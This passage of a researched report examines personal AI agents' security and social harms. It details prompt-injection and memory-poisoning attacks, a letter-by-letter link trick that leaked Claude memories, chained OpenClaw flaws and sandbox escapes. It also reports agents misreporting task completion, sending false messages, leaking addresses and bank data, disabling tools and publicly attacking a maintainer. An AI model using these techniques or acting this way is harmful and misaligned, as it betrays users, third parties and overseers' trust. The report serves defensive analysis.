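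Closing one of the three outlets leaves 50 paths (5 × 5 × 2), and closing all three leaves none. Removing one of the five entry points leaves 60. Closing an outlet removes more paths because there are fewer outlets than entry points. Disconnecting the browser entirely removes an entry point, a store and an outlet, which leaves 32 paths (4 × 4 × 2).

These numbers don't measure risk. A path that runs from a stranger's email to the tax folder and out through a web request is far more worrying than one that reveals a lunch date. A better estimate would multiply each path's probability by its damage and add up the results. A path that works once in 1,000 attempts and costs the user $50,000 would count for $50 per attempt. But the probabilities change with every new model and software update.

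The count also includes paths that a well-designed runtime blocks. It treats the browser as a single outlet, although the browser can reach millions of addresses and may need several restrictions to close properly. The count covers only theft, so an agent with no paths left could still delete the user's files.

### Conditions met in different sessions

Memory has a larger effect than the table shows, because it lets an attacker meet the conditions for theft at different times. In the table, it adds one entry point and one store, just as files do.

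The Rule of Two applies to a session, which Meta treats as starting with a fresh context window. A personal agent's context is rarely fresh, because the runtime loads saved memories into it. Suppose an agent does research on Monday in a browser with no private data. This session has properties A and C, so the rule allows the agent to work unsupervised. Instructions on a web page cause the agent to save a memory that the user's accountant has a new email address, which is actually the attacker's. On Thursday the user asks the agent to send the accountant some tax papers. This session has B and C, and the agent reads nothing new from outside, so the rule again allows it to work unsupervised, and it sends the papers to the attacker.

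Meta doesn't specify whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state, but the answer wouldn't matter in this example because Monday's session already has property C. Thursday's session also has property A because of the saved note, and a check of new input alone would miss it.

A stricter version of the rule would give a session property A if it reads untrusted content or loads anything saved in an earlier session that had A. But once one web page had influenced the memory, every session that loaded that memory would have A, and the agent could no longer both use private data and act on it without supervision. Labels on individual memories, like OpenClaw's, would limit this to sessions that load the suspect notes, provided the labels are complete. Relying on the model not to save such notes looks unwise, since agents in earlier tests stored nearly every false fact that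 researchers sent them.

Memory can also supply the private data. A user who has never connected an account may still have told the agent a great deal.

### How Claude leaked memories through links

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this in Claude's ordinary chat product. The attack needed no code execution, experimental settings or extra connectors.

Claude's memory has two parts. A daily process condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which are added to every new conversation, and a search tool can look through the full history. Claude's page-fetching tool blocked the obvious leak, an address with Ayush Paul's name added to the end, but it accepted addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. This let Claude follow links as a person would, but it also let a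 site's owner decide which addresses were available. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with another set of links for the next letter. Claude followed the links to spell out "ayush-paul" in ten steps, and the server recorded each request.

Twenty-six letters and a hyphen allow 27¹⁰ ten-character strings, or about 206 trillion. Paul didn't have to create a page for each because the server generated pages only when Claude requested them. Radware's ZombieAgent had used a similar trick the year before.

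The attack still depended on Claude complying. Simple injections were unreliable, and a fake loyalty scheme seemed too contrived. The attack worked with a coffee shop's website that displayed a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from bots. The page said that AI assistants could get in by identifying their user letter by letter. The site showed this check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person investigating the site wouldn't have seen it.

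Claude leaked Paul's name, employer and home town, with no sign of the leak in the conversation. Home towns are a common answer to security questions, and Paul points out that a long chat history could also be used for blackmail or impersonation.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by preventing the tool from following links it finds in fetched pages, according to Willison (2026). It paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The fix removes one way for data to leave but keeps the memory and the browsing. It also makes Claude less capable, since it can no longer go from a hotel's home page to its room prices unless a search returns the prices page or the user supplies the address.

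### Content, tools and memory in OpenClaw

Paul's attack linked a web page to a memory. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how attacks spread through a whole agent. For their benchmark, PASB (Personalized Agent Security Bench), released in February, they ran OpenClaw in an isolated environment with fake secrets, a website they controlled and tools whose replies they could alter. Their formal definition counts an attack as successful if the agent reveals a secret, takes a forbidden action or causes harm after the attacker has stopped sending anything.

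For the test of outside content, the researchers collected 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including 22 for sending messages, 20 for exporting data and 18 for handling money. The user made an unrelated request, and the result of the agent's first tool call contained an injected instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent used the target skill in its next step. The table shows the success rates for the strongest attack, which combined several techniques.

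| Model | No defence | Markers around inputs | Protective text around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |

In every setting, the agent called some tool in at least 93.8% of trials. The attacks mostly changed which tool it used, so a monitor that watched only for unusual amounts of activity would probably have missed them.

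A further 160 cases tested memory. Depending on the model, attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory in 54.0% to 62.5% of cases and altered a marked item in 60.4% to 71.5%. Both attacks succeeded less often against short-term context, where extraction worked in 33.5% to 41.0% of cases and alteration in 46.1% to 57.3%. The best defence, a set of instructions restricting what the agent could do, reduced long-term alterations to between 17.3% and 20.4%.

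Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks can spread across stages and build up over time. That is plausible, but they measured each step separately. The content test ends when the agent calls a skill, and the memory alterations came from instructions given directly to the agent, which assumes the attacker can already talk to it. So multiplying the rates wouldn't give the success rate of an attack that goes from a web page to a tool to the memory.

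The defences may also look better than they are, because the reported attacks follow five fixed patterns. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which attackers who could adapt got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences were near zero.

All three models in PASB date from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current products. In the July 2026 tests of Claude Code, none of 720 injections worked. But in September, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked the same product into running an attacker's code, starting from a request to summarise a website. The attack worked up to 80% of the time, which was its best result, not its average. Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed.

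### Chains of flaws in the runtime

Ordinary software flaws can combine in the same way. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) by the part of the system at fault. The advisories were filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

| Layer | Role | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
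| Gateway connection | Links the other parts and checks their credentials | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Determines which commands can run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add outside instructions and code | 28 | 6.0% |
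| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and links between agents | Connect OpenClaw to its surroundings | 6 | 1.3% |

More than half of the advisories concern the gateway and the chat channels, the parts that connect everything else. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high.

The small number of advisories for the context window doesn't mean that prompt injection is a minor risk. An advisory usually describes a specific mistake that a programmer can fix, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in text isn't one. That number would probably have been higher if each successful injection had counted as a new flaw. The totals also depend on where researchers looked, and OpenClaw attracted a lot of attention in those weeks.

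Three flaws, each rated moderate or high, together gave an attacker control of the user's computer:

1. OpenClaw's messaging code accepted any web address as the location of the gateway.
2. The agent's own tools accepted one too, so a single tool request could make OpenClaw connect to an attacker's server. It sent its access token as part of connecting.
3. Anyone with that token could use the gateway to rewrite the list of commands that were allowed to run without approval. The attacker could add a program to the list and have it run with the user's full privileges.

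A flaw that leaks a token is harmful on its own, as is one that lets the token's holder rewrite the approval list, but an attacker who combines them can turn one tool request into full control. Each part of OpenClaw relied on an assumption that seemed reasonable for that part alone, for example that anyone allowed to run commands could also be trusted to change the rules for running them.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as unauthenticated, meaning the attacker needs no login. The attacker must still influence the model's tool request, most likely through a prompt injection, so a model that resisted the injection would have prevented this attack. The developers fixed all three flaws. Removing the ability to change the approval list would alone have broken this chain, but a stolen token would still have given the attacker other powers.

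Another advisory shows how an attack could cross between sessions without using memory. OpenClaw lets an agent in one session send a message to another. The receiving session stored that message as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who influenced one session could give orders to any other session that session could message. The fix labels such messages with their origin and keeps them out of the notes that OpenClaw saves from a session.

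Some attack chains include the user. A skill on ClawHub was presented as a source of financial data, but its instructions listed a helper program that had to be installed first. The agent passed this requirement on to the user, and the program was malware. A user who followed the advice would have run it by hand, outside every check that OpenClaw applies to its own commands. Blocking the agent's outgoing channels wouldn't have helped, because the malware could use the computer's own connection.

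Commercial products have had similar problems. TechRadar reports that the security company Oasis combined three flaws in Claude into a complete attack, from reaching a chosen victim to stealing their data. The attack used an invisible prompt injection, a leak through Anthropic's API, and links that redirected people from a trusted address to another site. Anthropic had fixed one flaw and was working on the other two at the time of the report.

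A chain can also cross from one computer to another. Claude's Dispatch feature let people send work from a phone or browser to the Claude desktop app, which can run commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on the desktop, even if the browser was on a different machine signed in to the same account. A malicious extension on someone's home computer could therefore run code on their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman notes that Cowork and Claude Code's remote control still let a website direct an agent on the user's computer.

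## Harm to physical safety, relationships and reputation

The effects of a message that an agent has already sent depend on the recipient, who may drive across town, turn down another offer or decide that the user can't be trusted. Losing control of a laptop is easier to deal with, because the user can wipe it and change their passwords. Security tests mostly measure stolen data and damaged files, although Wang, Tu and colleagues included scenarios with social consequences in their work on poisoned memory.

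A false or misplaced message from an agent can do harm even when the recipient acts in good faith, such as a buyer who turns up at the time and place the agent gave. A data leak can also put someone in danger, for instance by revealing where they live, but usually only when somebody misuses the data.

### Why a correction falls short

Sending a correction rarely undoes all the effects of a bad message on its recipient. Psychologists have found that people keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong, which they call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. Fewer did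 so if the correction included a different cause for the fire.

If everyday messages work the same way, "please ignore my last email" is a weak correction. "My AI agent sent that without asking me" should work better because it explains where the message came from. The recipient also learns that software has been answering them, and cannot check whether the excuse is true. A close friend may accept it at once, but a customer or stranger has less reason to.

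A correction also has to reach everyone who saw the original, which is easy after an email to one person but nearly impossible after others have copied a public post.

### Contextual integrity

Even an accurate message can do harm if it goes to the wrong people. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, argues that every social setting has norms about what people share and on what terms, and that a flow of information that breaks those norms is a breach of privacy. Information is therefore not simply private or public. A doctor can discuss a diagnosis with the patient, for example, but emailing it to the patient's employer would be a breach.

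The developed theory describes each flow by five things:

(sender, recipient, subject, type of information, transmission principle)

The subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, for a fee or because the law requires it. Changing any one of the five can turn a proper flow into a breach. For example, someone selling furniture from home has to give the buyer an address, which is normal once the seller has agreed to a visit. If the buyer gets the address before then, the flow can be a breach even though only the transmission principle has changed.

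An agent's permissions cover accounts and tools. A user can let an agent read a bank account and write to a chat channel, but the runtime usually has no rule about whether the agent may post bank details in that channel. The model has to work out the privacy norm for itself. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models were much better at stating such norms than at following them. Models mostly gave the right answer when asked whether a disclosure would be acceptable. When the same models acted as agents and wrote the message, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.7%, even with instructions to protect privacy. Both models are now old, and current ones probably do better, but any gap between knowing a norm and following it still matters for an agent, because it sends messages itself.

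The theory is less helpful where no norm exists yet. For example, people disagree about whether an assistant may tell a colleague that its user is at a clinic. A human secretary would know which colleagues are the user's friends, but an assistant might not. Nissenbaum rejects new practices that break established norms by default, but she allows them if they serve the purposes of the setting better, and people can disagree about whether agents do.

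### Matt Robb's keyboard

In September 2026, a stranger came to Matt Robb's door because of a keyboard he was selling. Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had listed it on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars, according to 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！”曝Meta Muse「替人办事」翻车*, a Chinese news report based partly on his screenshots. On 26 September he let Muse handle the sale. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house without telling*, that he "went into it like a guinea pig".

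Muse accepted an offer that Robb later called lowball. Replies from Robb's account specified that the keyboard was for pickup only, and the buyer agreed to come between eight and ten that evening. He reached the building at about 9:15 pm, photographed the entrance and sent several messages. At 9:27, he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. This timeline comes from a screenshot of Muse's own summary, reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Robb says he heard about the sale only late that night.

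Robb had authorised some of this. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) relays Business Insider's account of the settings he chose.

| What Muse did | What Robb had authorised |
|---|---|
| Answered messages about the keyboard | He approved automatic replies |
| Gave the buyer his home address | He entered it as the pickup location, but says Muse never asked whether it could share it |
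| Accepted a low offer | He let Muse handle the sale, but says he didn't know about the offer |
| Arranged a visit that evening | He says Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived |
| Told the buyer that he was there | Nothing he approved covered this, and it was false |

David Singleton of the Muse team said publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned" that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed that this had happened in his case. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, said it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

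Both accounts could be partly right. The software may have treated an address in a pickup field, together with permission to reply automatically, as consent, while Robb evidently thought he was agreeing to something narrower. Singleton's statement describes earlier cases, so it is weak evidence about this one, and Robb's account rests largely on his own word and the screenshots he chose to publish. The 9:27 message is easier to judge because no setting could have made it true, and an agent that didn't know where Robb was had no basis for sending it.

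The buyer was worse off than Robb. He had driven half an hour at night to a stranger's building and waited about 20 minutes. He thought Robb had agreed to meet him, but Robb didn't know he was coming. The buyer asked why the seller had wasted his time. At 10:27, Robb's account sent an apology, saying that something had come up and offering to try another day. The buyer replied that he would consider it only if Robb brought the keyboard to him.

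华尔街见闻 credits that apology to Robb, but according to Constantin, Muse told Robb that it had sent an apology from his account. If Muse wrote it, the apology added a second falsehood by saying that something had come up, when Robb hadn't known about the appointment. The buyer would also have been arguing with Muse, rather than Robb, about a false statement Muse had sent.

Robb lives in a building with security, which limited the danger to him. An angrier buyer, or someone only pretending to want a keyboard, would have got much closer to the occupants of a house. The buyer still knows where Robb lives, but Sataua reported in October that the two had made amends and that Meta had contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong.

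Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. That may help, but the model could lose the instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did when it summarised a long conversation. Arntz recommends requiring approval before an agent shares anything sensitive, and using a public meeting place for sales. The meeting place is the more robust measure because an agent can't reveal a home address that the user never entered, though it wouldn't have saved the buyer a wasted trip.

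### Bank balances in Slack and three lawyers on one thread

A disclosure can cause harm even when the user knows or chose to contact every recipient. Shane Mac, a technology executive and investor, connected an agent called Grok Bot to his bank account. He said it then "posted my personal bank balances into our company Slack". *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post also showed what he spent money on.

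Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. Using separate agents for finance and work is a sensible way to keep a bank account away from a work channel, but only if the agents can't open the same files. If they can, together they have the same reach as a single agent doing both jobs. Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in skills that shared a container.

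It was appropriate for Mac, his bank and the agent to have his balances, but the Slack post showed them to people whose pay he may help decide. He can delete the post, but his colleagues will remember roughly what it said, and they may think of it the next time he turns down a request for a raise.

The second case, from July 2026, involved less sensitive information. ChatGPT was supposed to get quotes from three lawyers, and it put all three on one email thread, although the user had no reason to introduce them to one another. Each lawyer could see who else was competing for the work, and if one replied to everybody, the others would also see the price.

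A list of approved recipients, a common safeguard for email, would not have prevented this, because all three addresses were correct. An approval screen might not have helped either, unless the user noticed that there was one message instead of three. A narrower rule would have worked, such as requiring the agent to write separately to people who aren't already in a conversation together. The drawback is small, though the agent would need an exception for introductions and group invitations.

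### The same results with an attacker

No attacker took part in any of these three cases. Hed Kovetz, a security expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, worries that agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond what their users told them to do. The two can look identical in practice, because each of the three agents used a channel it was allowed to use, and an agent under an attacker's influence would do the same.

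Robb says Muse gave out his address when the buyer asked, so a stalker who recognised one of his listings could have got it by making an offer and asking, without any prompt injection. The false "Yep I'm here!" might have been less dangerous than a true answer. An agent that checks its user's calendar or phone location before replying to "are you home?" would tell a burglar whether the user is out.

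The Slack leak would have taken a little more work. A document that the finance agent reads, such as an invoice, could contain an instruction to post a weekly summary to the team channel. An attacker already in that channel, perhaps a resentful colleague, could then read the balances. Because the data would stay within the company's own software, limits on outside web addresses, which stop many of the leaks in earlier demonstrations, wouldn't apply. One of the lawyers could have hidden a request in an automatic reply, asking the agent to copy in every other firm.

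An attacker can also choose when private information is exposed and who sees it. Mac's balances went to whoever was in the channel, but someone who wanted to embarrass him could have waited to expose them during a pay dispute.

### A live test with twenty researchers

Three incidents can't show how agents behave when many people deal with them at once, some dishonestly. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by running six OpenClaw agents around the clock. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and unrestricted shell access. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to their owners, other people and sometimes each other on the chat service Discord.

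For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. Shapira and colleagues wrote up 11 cases that went wrong and five attempts that failed. Several of the 11 involved people other than the owner:

- **A private email.** An agent declined to give a non-owner the social security number in an email. Asked to forward the whole email instead, it did so without removing the number.
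- **A secret.** Someone wanted an agent to delete an email containing confidential information. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email client altogether, without properly checking that the information was gone.
- **A false owner.** A researcher took the owner's display name. In a new private channel, where the agent had no earlier messages to compare, it accepted the researcher as its owner.
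- **A false accusation.** A researcher posing as the owner gave an agent an invented story about a named person, and the agent passed it on to its contacts.

The first case is a clear failure of contextual integrity. The agent applied a norm to the social security number when it was the topic, but not when it was one line in a longer document. A filter that looks for social security numbers in outgoing mail would have caught it, but such a filter would miss a sentence about someone's illness.

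In several of the 11 cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. A person who is wrongly told that a message containing their secret has been deleted may stop worrying and do nothing to protect themselves, so they would be better off with an agent that admitted it couldn't delete the message.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They identified a broadcast prompt injection as a violation of their policies. In other cases, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email, declined to alter data directly when it had access only through a proper interface, and rejected an attempt at social engineering. In the last case, agents coordinated with one another over suspicious requests to look at their configuration files. Attacks worked better when the requests looked legitimate. For example, one agent spread a false story because it seemed to come from its owner.

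The study does not try to measure success rates. Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The study shows what can happen to agents with very few restrictions, running on models that newer ones have since replaced. It is less informative about agents acting alone, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and scheduled runs often failed to start.

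Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out a well-defined part of a task, while a level 3 agent would also recognise when a situation was beyond it and hand over to a person. Muse acted like a level 2 agent on the evening Robb's buyer arrived. It could negotiate a price, but when the buyer was standing outside and nobody came down, it should have contacted Robb before sending another reply.

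### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The false accusation in *Agents of Chaos* began with a person who wanted the agent to spread it, but it is much less clear that anyone wanted this in another case from the same month.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his earlier work on the project and published a blog post attacking him by name. In the post, the agent accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. It later published an apology.

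Several days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and said they had supervised the agent with little more than short replies. But the operator had given the agent the means to publish, and had let it run with instructions in its persona file to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written and published the post without specific instructions.

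The operator's anonymous account isn't strong evidence, because the operator has the most to lose. Even if it is entirely accurate, the operator played a considerable part. It was foreseeable that an agent with a combative persona, a public blog and no review could harm someone, even if this particular post was not. Requiring approval for each post would have stopped this one, but the experiment would no longer have been very autonomous.

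Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post and hadn't seen his reply, the original discussion or the apology. Within days, the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that a separate AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site had to retract the article.

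He also worried about software that might later search for his name. An employer's AI system could find the accusation and include it in a summary of his job application, without mentioning that the author was an agent whose code he had rejected. He could respond more easily than most people because he has a blog and the story attracted wide attention. If the target had been someone without either, a search for their name might have turned up only the accusation.

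### People who never chose the agent

Shambaugh hadn't installed the agent, agreed to its terms or chosen its settings. People who have emailed someone who now uses an agent are in the same position. When a user connects a mailbox, the agent can read years of messages that friends, relatives, patients or clients meant only for the user. Sataua notes that agents work better the more they know about a user, and perhaps also about the user's friends, family and colleagues.

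An agent can also infer things that no contact wrote down. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location From an Amazon* (2026) describes an early test in which Muse inferred where a user's family lived from a shipping address. The shop had kept the address after someone sent the relatives a parcel, so their location was revealed without their doing anything.

A personal agent can spread private information from old emails without anyone intending it. For example, it might save a remark about a friend's divorce from a 2019 email to its memory, retrieve it during an unrelated search and include it in a message to a mutual friend. Email never gave senders much protection, since recipients could always forward messages and mail providers already store them, but a remark like this would previously have sat unread in the inbox.

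Contacts have fewer remedies than users do. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can withdraw an agent's access later but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. OpenAI lets users stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, though this doesn't automatically delete what the agent already has. Users can also ask the company to correct or delete personal information. The owner would run OpenClaw's planned "forget" command, so a contact would have to know that the agent had stored something about them before they could ask the owner to delete it.

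European data protection law has a similar gap. It exempts purely personal activities, so it mostly doesn't govern a user who gives an agent access to private letters, but it does apply to the companies that provide the service. The user's contacts can in principle ask such a company what data it holds about them, but they first need to find out which of their friends use an agent and which company provides it.

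Users could reduce the exposure by connecting only recent mail or excluding certain people and folders. Either restriction makes the agent less useful to the user in order to protect other people, who will probably never know about it.

### Whether an agent should identify itself

People who receive an agent's messages could at least learn that software is writing to them, unlike contacts whose old messages the agent stores. In the published exchange, Robb's buyer got no such notice and read a first-person reply that appeared to come from the seller.

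The main argument for disclosure is that people would act differently if they knew they were dealing with an agent. A buyer who knew that software had made the appointment might have asked the owner to confirm it before driving half an hour. The three lawyers might have guessed that the shared thread was an accident. Disclosure would also make later corrections more believable, since "my agent got that wrong" sounds less like an excuse when the original message was labelled as the agent's. People also seem to care about disclosure for its own sake. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote that staff there "really don't like" being asked for help by a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily have done the same work for the coworker.

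Brockman's remark is also an argument against disclosure. If people resent messages from agents, users who disclose will get less help than those who don't. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were chatbots. Disclosure may do much less harm in a 2026 email about a dinner booking than in a sales pitch from a 2019 chatbot. The experiment can also be read as the best evidence for disclosure, since it implies that many customers bought something they would have declined if they had known they were talking to a chatbot.

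Other objections are more practical. A label isn't very informative if it appears both on emails that an agent composed alone and on ones where it only fixed the spelling. Someone who uses an agent because of a disability might have to disclose that. Criminals won't comply, so people could start to trust unlabelled messages more than they should. And attackers can learn from an honest label that a language model reads the sender's inbox, which helps them write a prompt injection or a message designed to spread from agent to agent.

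The last objection seems weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost, without knowing which of them use an agent.

Existing laws address part of this problem. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule suits a company's chatbot better than an agent writing from its user's own account, where the recipient would reasonably expect the user. California's 2019 law on bots forbids using one to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But it defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or substantially all automated, so Robb's Marketplace account, which he also used himself, might well fall outside the definition.

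The case for disclosing that an agent sent a message is strongest when nobody has read the message before it goes out and the recipient is likely to travel, pay or sign something because of it. The case is weak when the user has checked and adopted the draft. A rule based on this distinction would have covered Robb's sale but exempted most assisted email. It would also need to require a way for recipients to reach the person behind the agent, because someone at a locked door gets little help from knowing that software sent "Yep I'm here!"

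### Who bears the harm

The table gives rough judgements about typical cases. This section also covers lost time, such as when an agent wrongly cancels a meeting, because the other guests lose time too.

| Harm | Who bears it | How soon someone notices | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a home address | The user and everyone who lives there | Within hours if the stranger visits; otherwise perhaps never | No, short of moving house |
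| Someone travels to a false appointment | The recipient, then the user through a bad rating | On arrival | No, though an apology or payment may settle it |
| Private finances appear in a work channel | The user | As soon as a colleague mentions it | The user can delete the post but not what people remember |
| Competing firms learn about each other | The user and the firms | When someone reads the list of recipients | No |
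| A contact's confidence reaches someone else | The contact | Often months later, if at all | No, and the friendship may suffer too |
| A customer pays a false invoice sent from the user's account | The customer and the user | When the real payment is overdue | A bank may recover the money; trust takes longer |
| A friend receives a cold or careless reply | The user and the friend | Perhaps never, if the friend says nothing | Usually, once they talk about it |
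| A public post attacks someone by name | The person named | Within days, or when a search turns it up | Only partly, because copies and first impressions remain |

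## Permissions, isolation and approvals, and what they cost

Most protection for a personal agent has to work before the agent acts, because some harms, such as a stranger learning the user's home address, can't be undone. Developers can make the model harder to manipulate or limit what it can do once it has been manipulated.

### Persuasion and containment

Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. Classifiers, usually smaller models, flag incoming text or proposed actions that look like an attack. Both make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers on Gray Swan's injection benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

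Isolation, permissions and blocks on outgoing data work regardless of what the model decides. If a password never enters the agent's sandbox, then an attacker, a careless user or a mistake by the model can't leak it from there. The model remains a source of risk even as it improves. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and Claude models have escaped a sandbox just to finish a task.

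A hard limit can fail if the code enforcing it is flawed. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software has been dependable, but a network filter the company wrote itself failed. A sandbox can also protect the computer without protecting the data inside the sandbox with the agent. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) describes research by the security company Lasso on NemoClaw, in which injections could still lead the sandboxed agent to leak data or rewrite its own instructions.

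An approval combines the two approaches. The runtime enforces the pause, but the person who makes the decision can be tired or misled.

### One request through Muse

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate security areas on each user's virtual machine. The agent works in one, an isolated container that Meta calls the runtime cell, and Sentinel and the stored credentials are in the other.

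Suppose a user asks Muse to send the latest electricity bill to a flatmate:

1. The phone app passes the request to the user's virtual machine, where the agent's runtime starts work inside the cell. Even a program with full administrator rights in the cell has only an ordinary account's rights outside it.
2. The agent asks to search the user's mail. It has no password or access token for the mail account, only a stand-in that is worthless to the mail provider.
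3. Sentinel decides whether the request may go out. If it agrees, it replaces the stand-in with the real token at the edge of the network, as Columbus explains.
4. The bill comes back into the cell and enters the model's context. Separate classifiers, also outside the cell, inspect what goes into the model and what comes out, looking for injections among other things.
5. The agent asks to send the bill. Sentinel can allow this, refuse it or hold it until the user approves.

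Meta says that nothing Muse does "reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it" (quoted by Gear Live, 2026). The stand-in tokens prevent an attacker who copies everything in the cell from logging in to the user's mail from another computer. But they don't solve Hardy's confused deputy problem, because a request that Sentinel approves carries the user's full authority, no matter who prompted it.

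Sentinel also can't protect data that the agent is allowed to send. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) described asking Muse to archive every file it could see and put the archive on his Google Drive. The archive unpacked to 6.8 GB and included memory files, logs and some cryptographic keys, though James didn't establish whether the keys worked. The export shows how much data could leave through one permitted connection. James requested it and connected the drive himself, so it wasn't a theft, and he didn't break out of the cell.

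To judge step 5 well, a gatekeeper needs to know both the destination and whether the program making the request has read anything private, including through a file that another program wrote. *Tether* (2026), a system published in November, monitors agents by tracking which programs start which others, the files they open, the data they pass between them and their network calls. It can apply rules that depend on what has already happened, such as blocking uploads by any program descended from one that opened the tax folder. Such rules risk blocking too much, because after an hour's work most of an assistant's programs may have read something private.

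### Broken boundaries and a stronger warning

The cell sits inside a virtual machine, which runs on Meta's servers. NebuSec's attack in November got out of the cell. Meta's engineers had already found ways out of the virtual machine before launch.

Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one of these flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Several were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. Repairs began on 27 August, 12 days before launch, and continued for weeks. Engineers cut the number of internal services that agents could reach and restricted the network addresses available to the agents' host machines. An anonymous Meta source called the results "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.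 One source's account of colleagues' opinions is weak evidence of a future breach, but Meta executives acknowledged the rush in an internal post.

Another flaw became public in late September. It could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, and through it to sensitive personal information, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. An outside researcher found the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Meta responded in part by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse.

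A warning can help someone decide whether to connect a medical account, but it doesn't protect accounts they have already connected. Meta's bounty programme probably does more to protect users. It pays up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Offering that much for an attack on one person suggests that Meta takes such injections seriously and doesn't think it has eliminated them.

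### Rules and checks in dots and Grok Bot

OpenAI lists broadly similar protections for dots: a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules set by the user, and a separate check before a dot acts. Users also define what a dot may do by itself.

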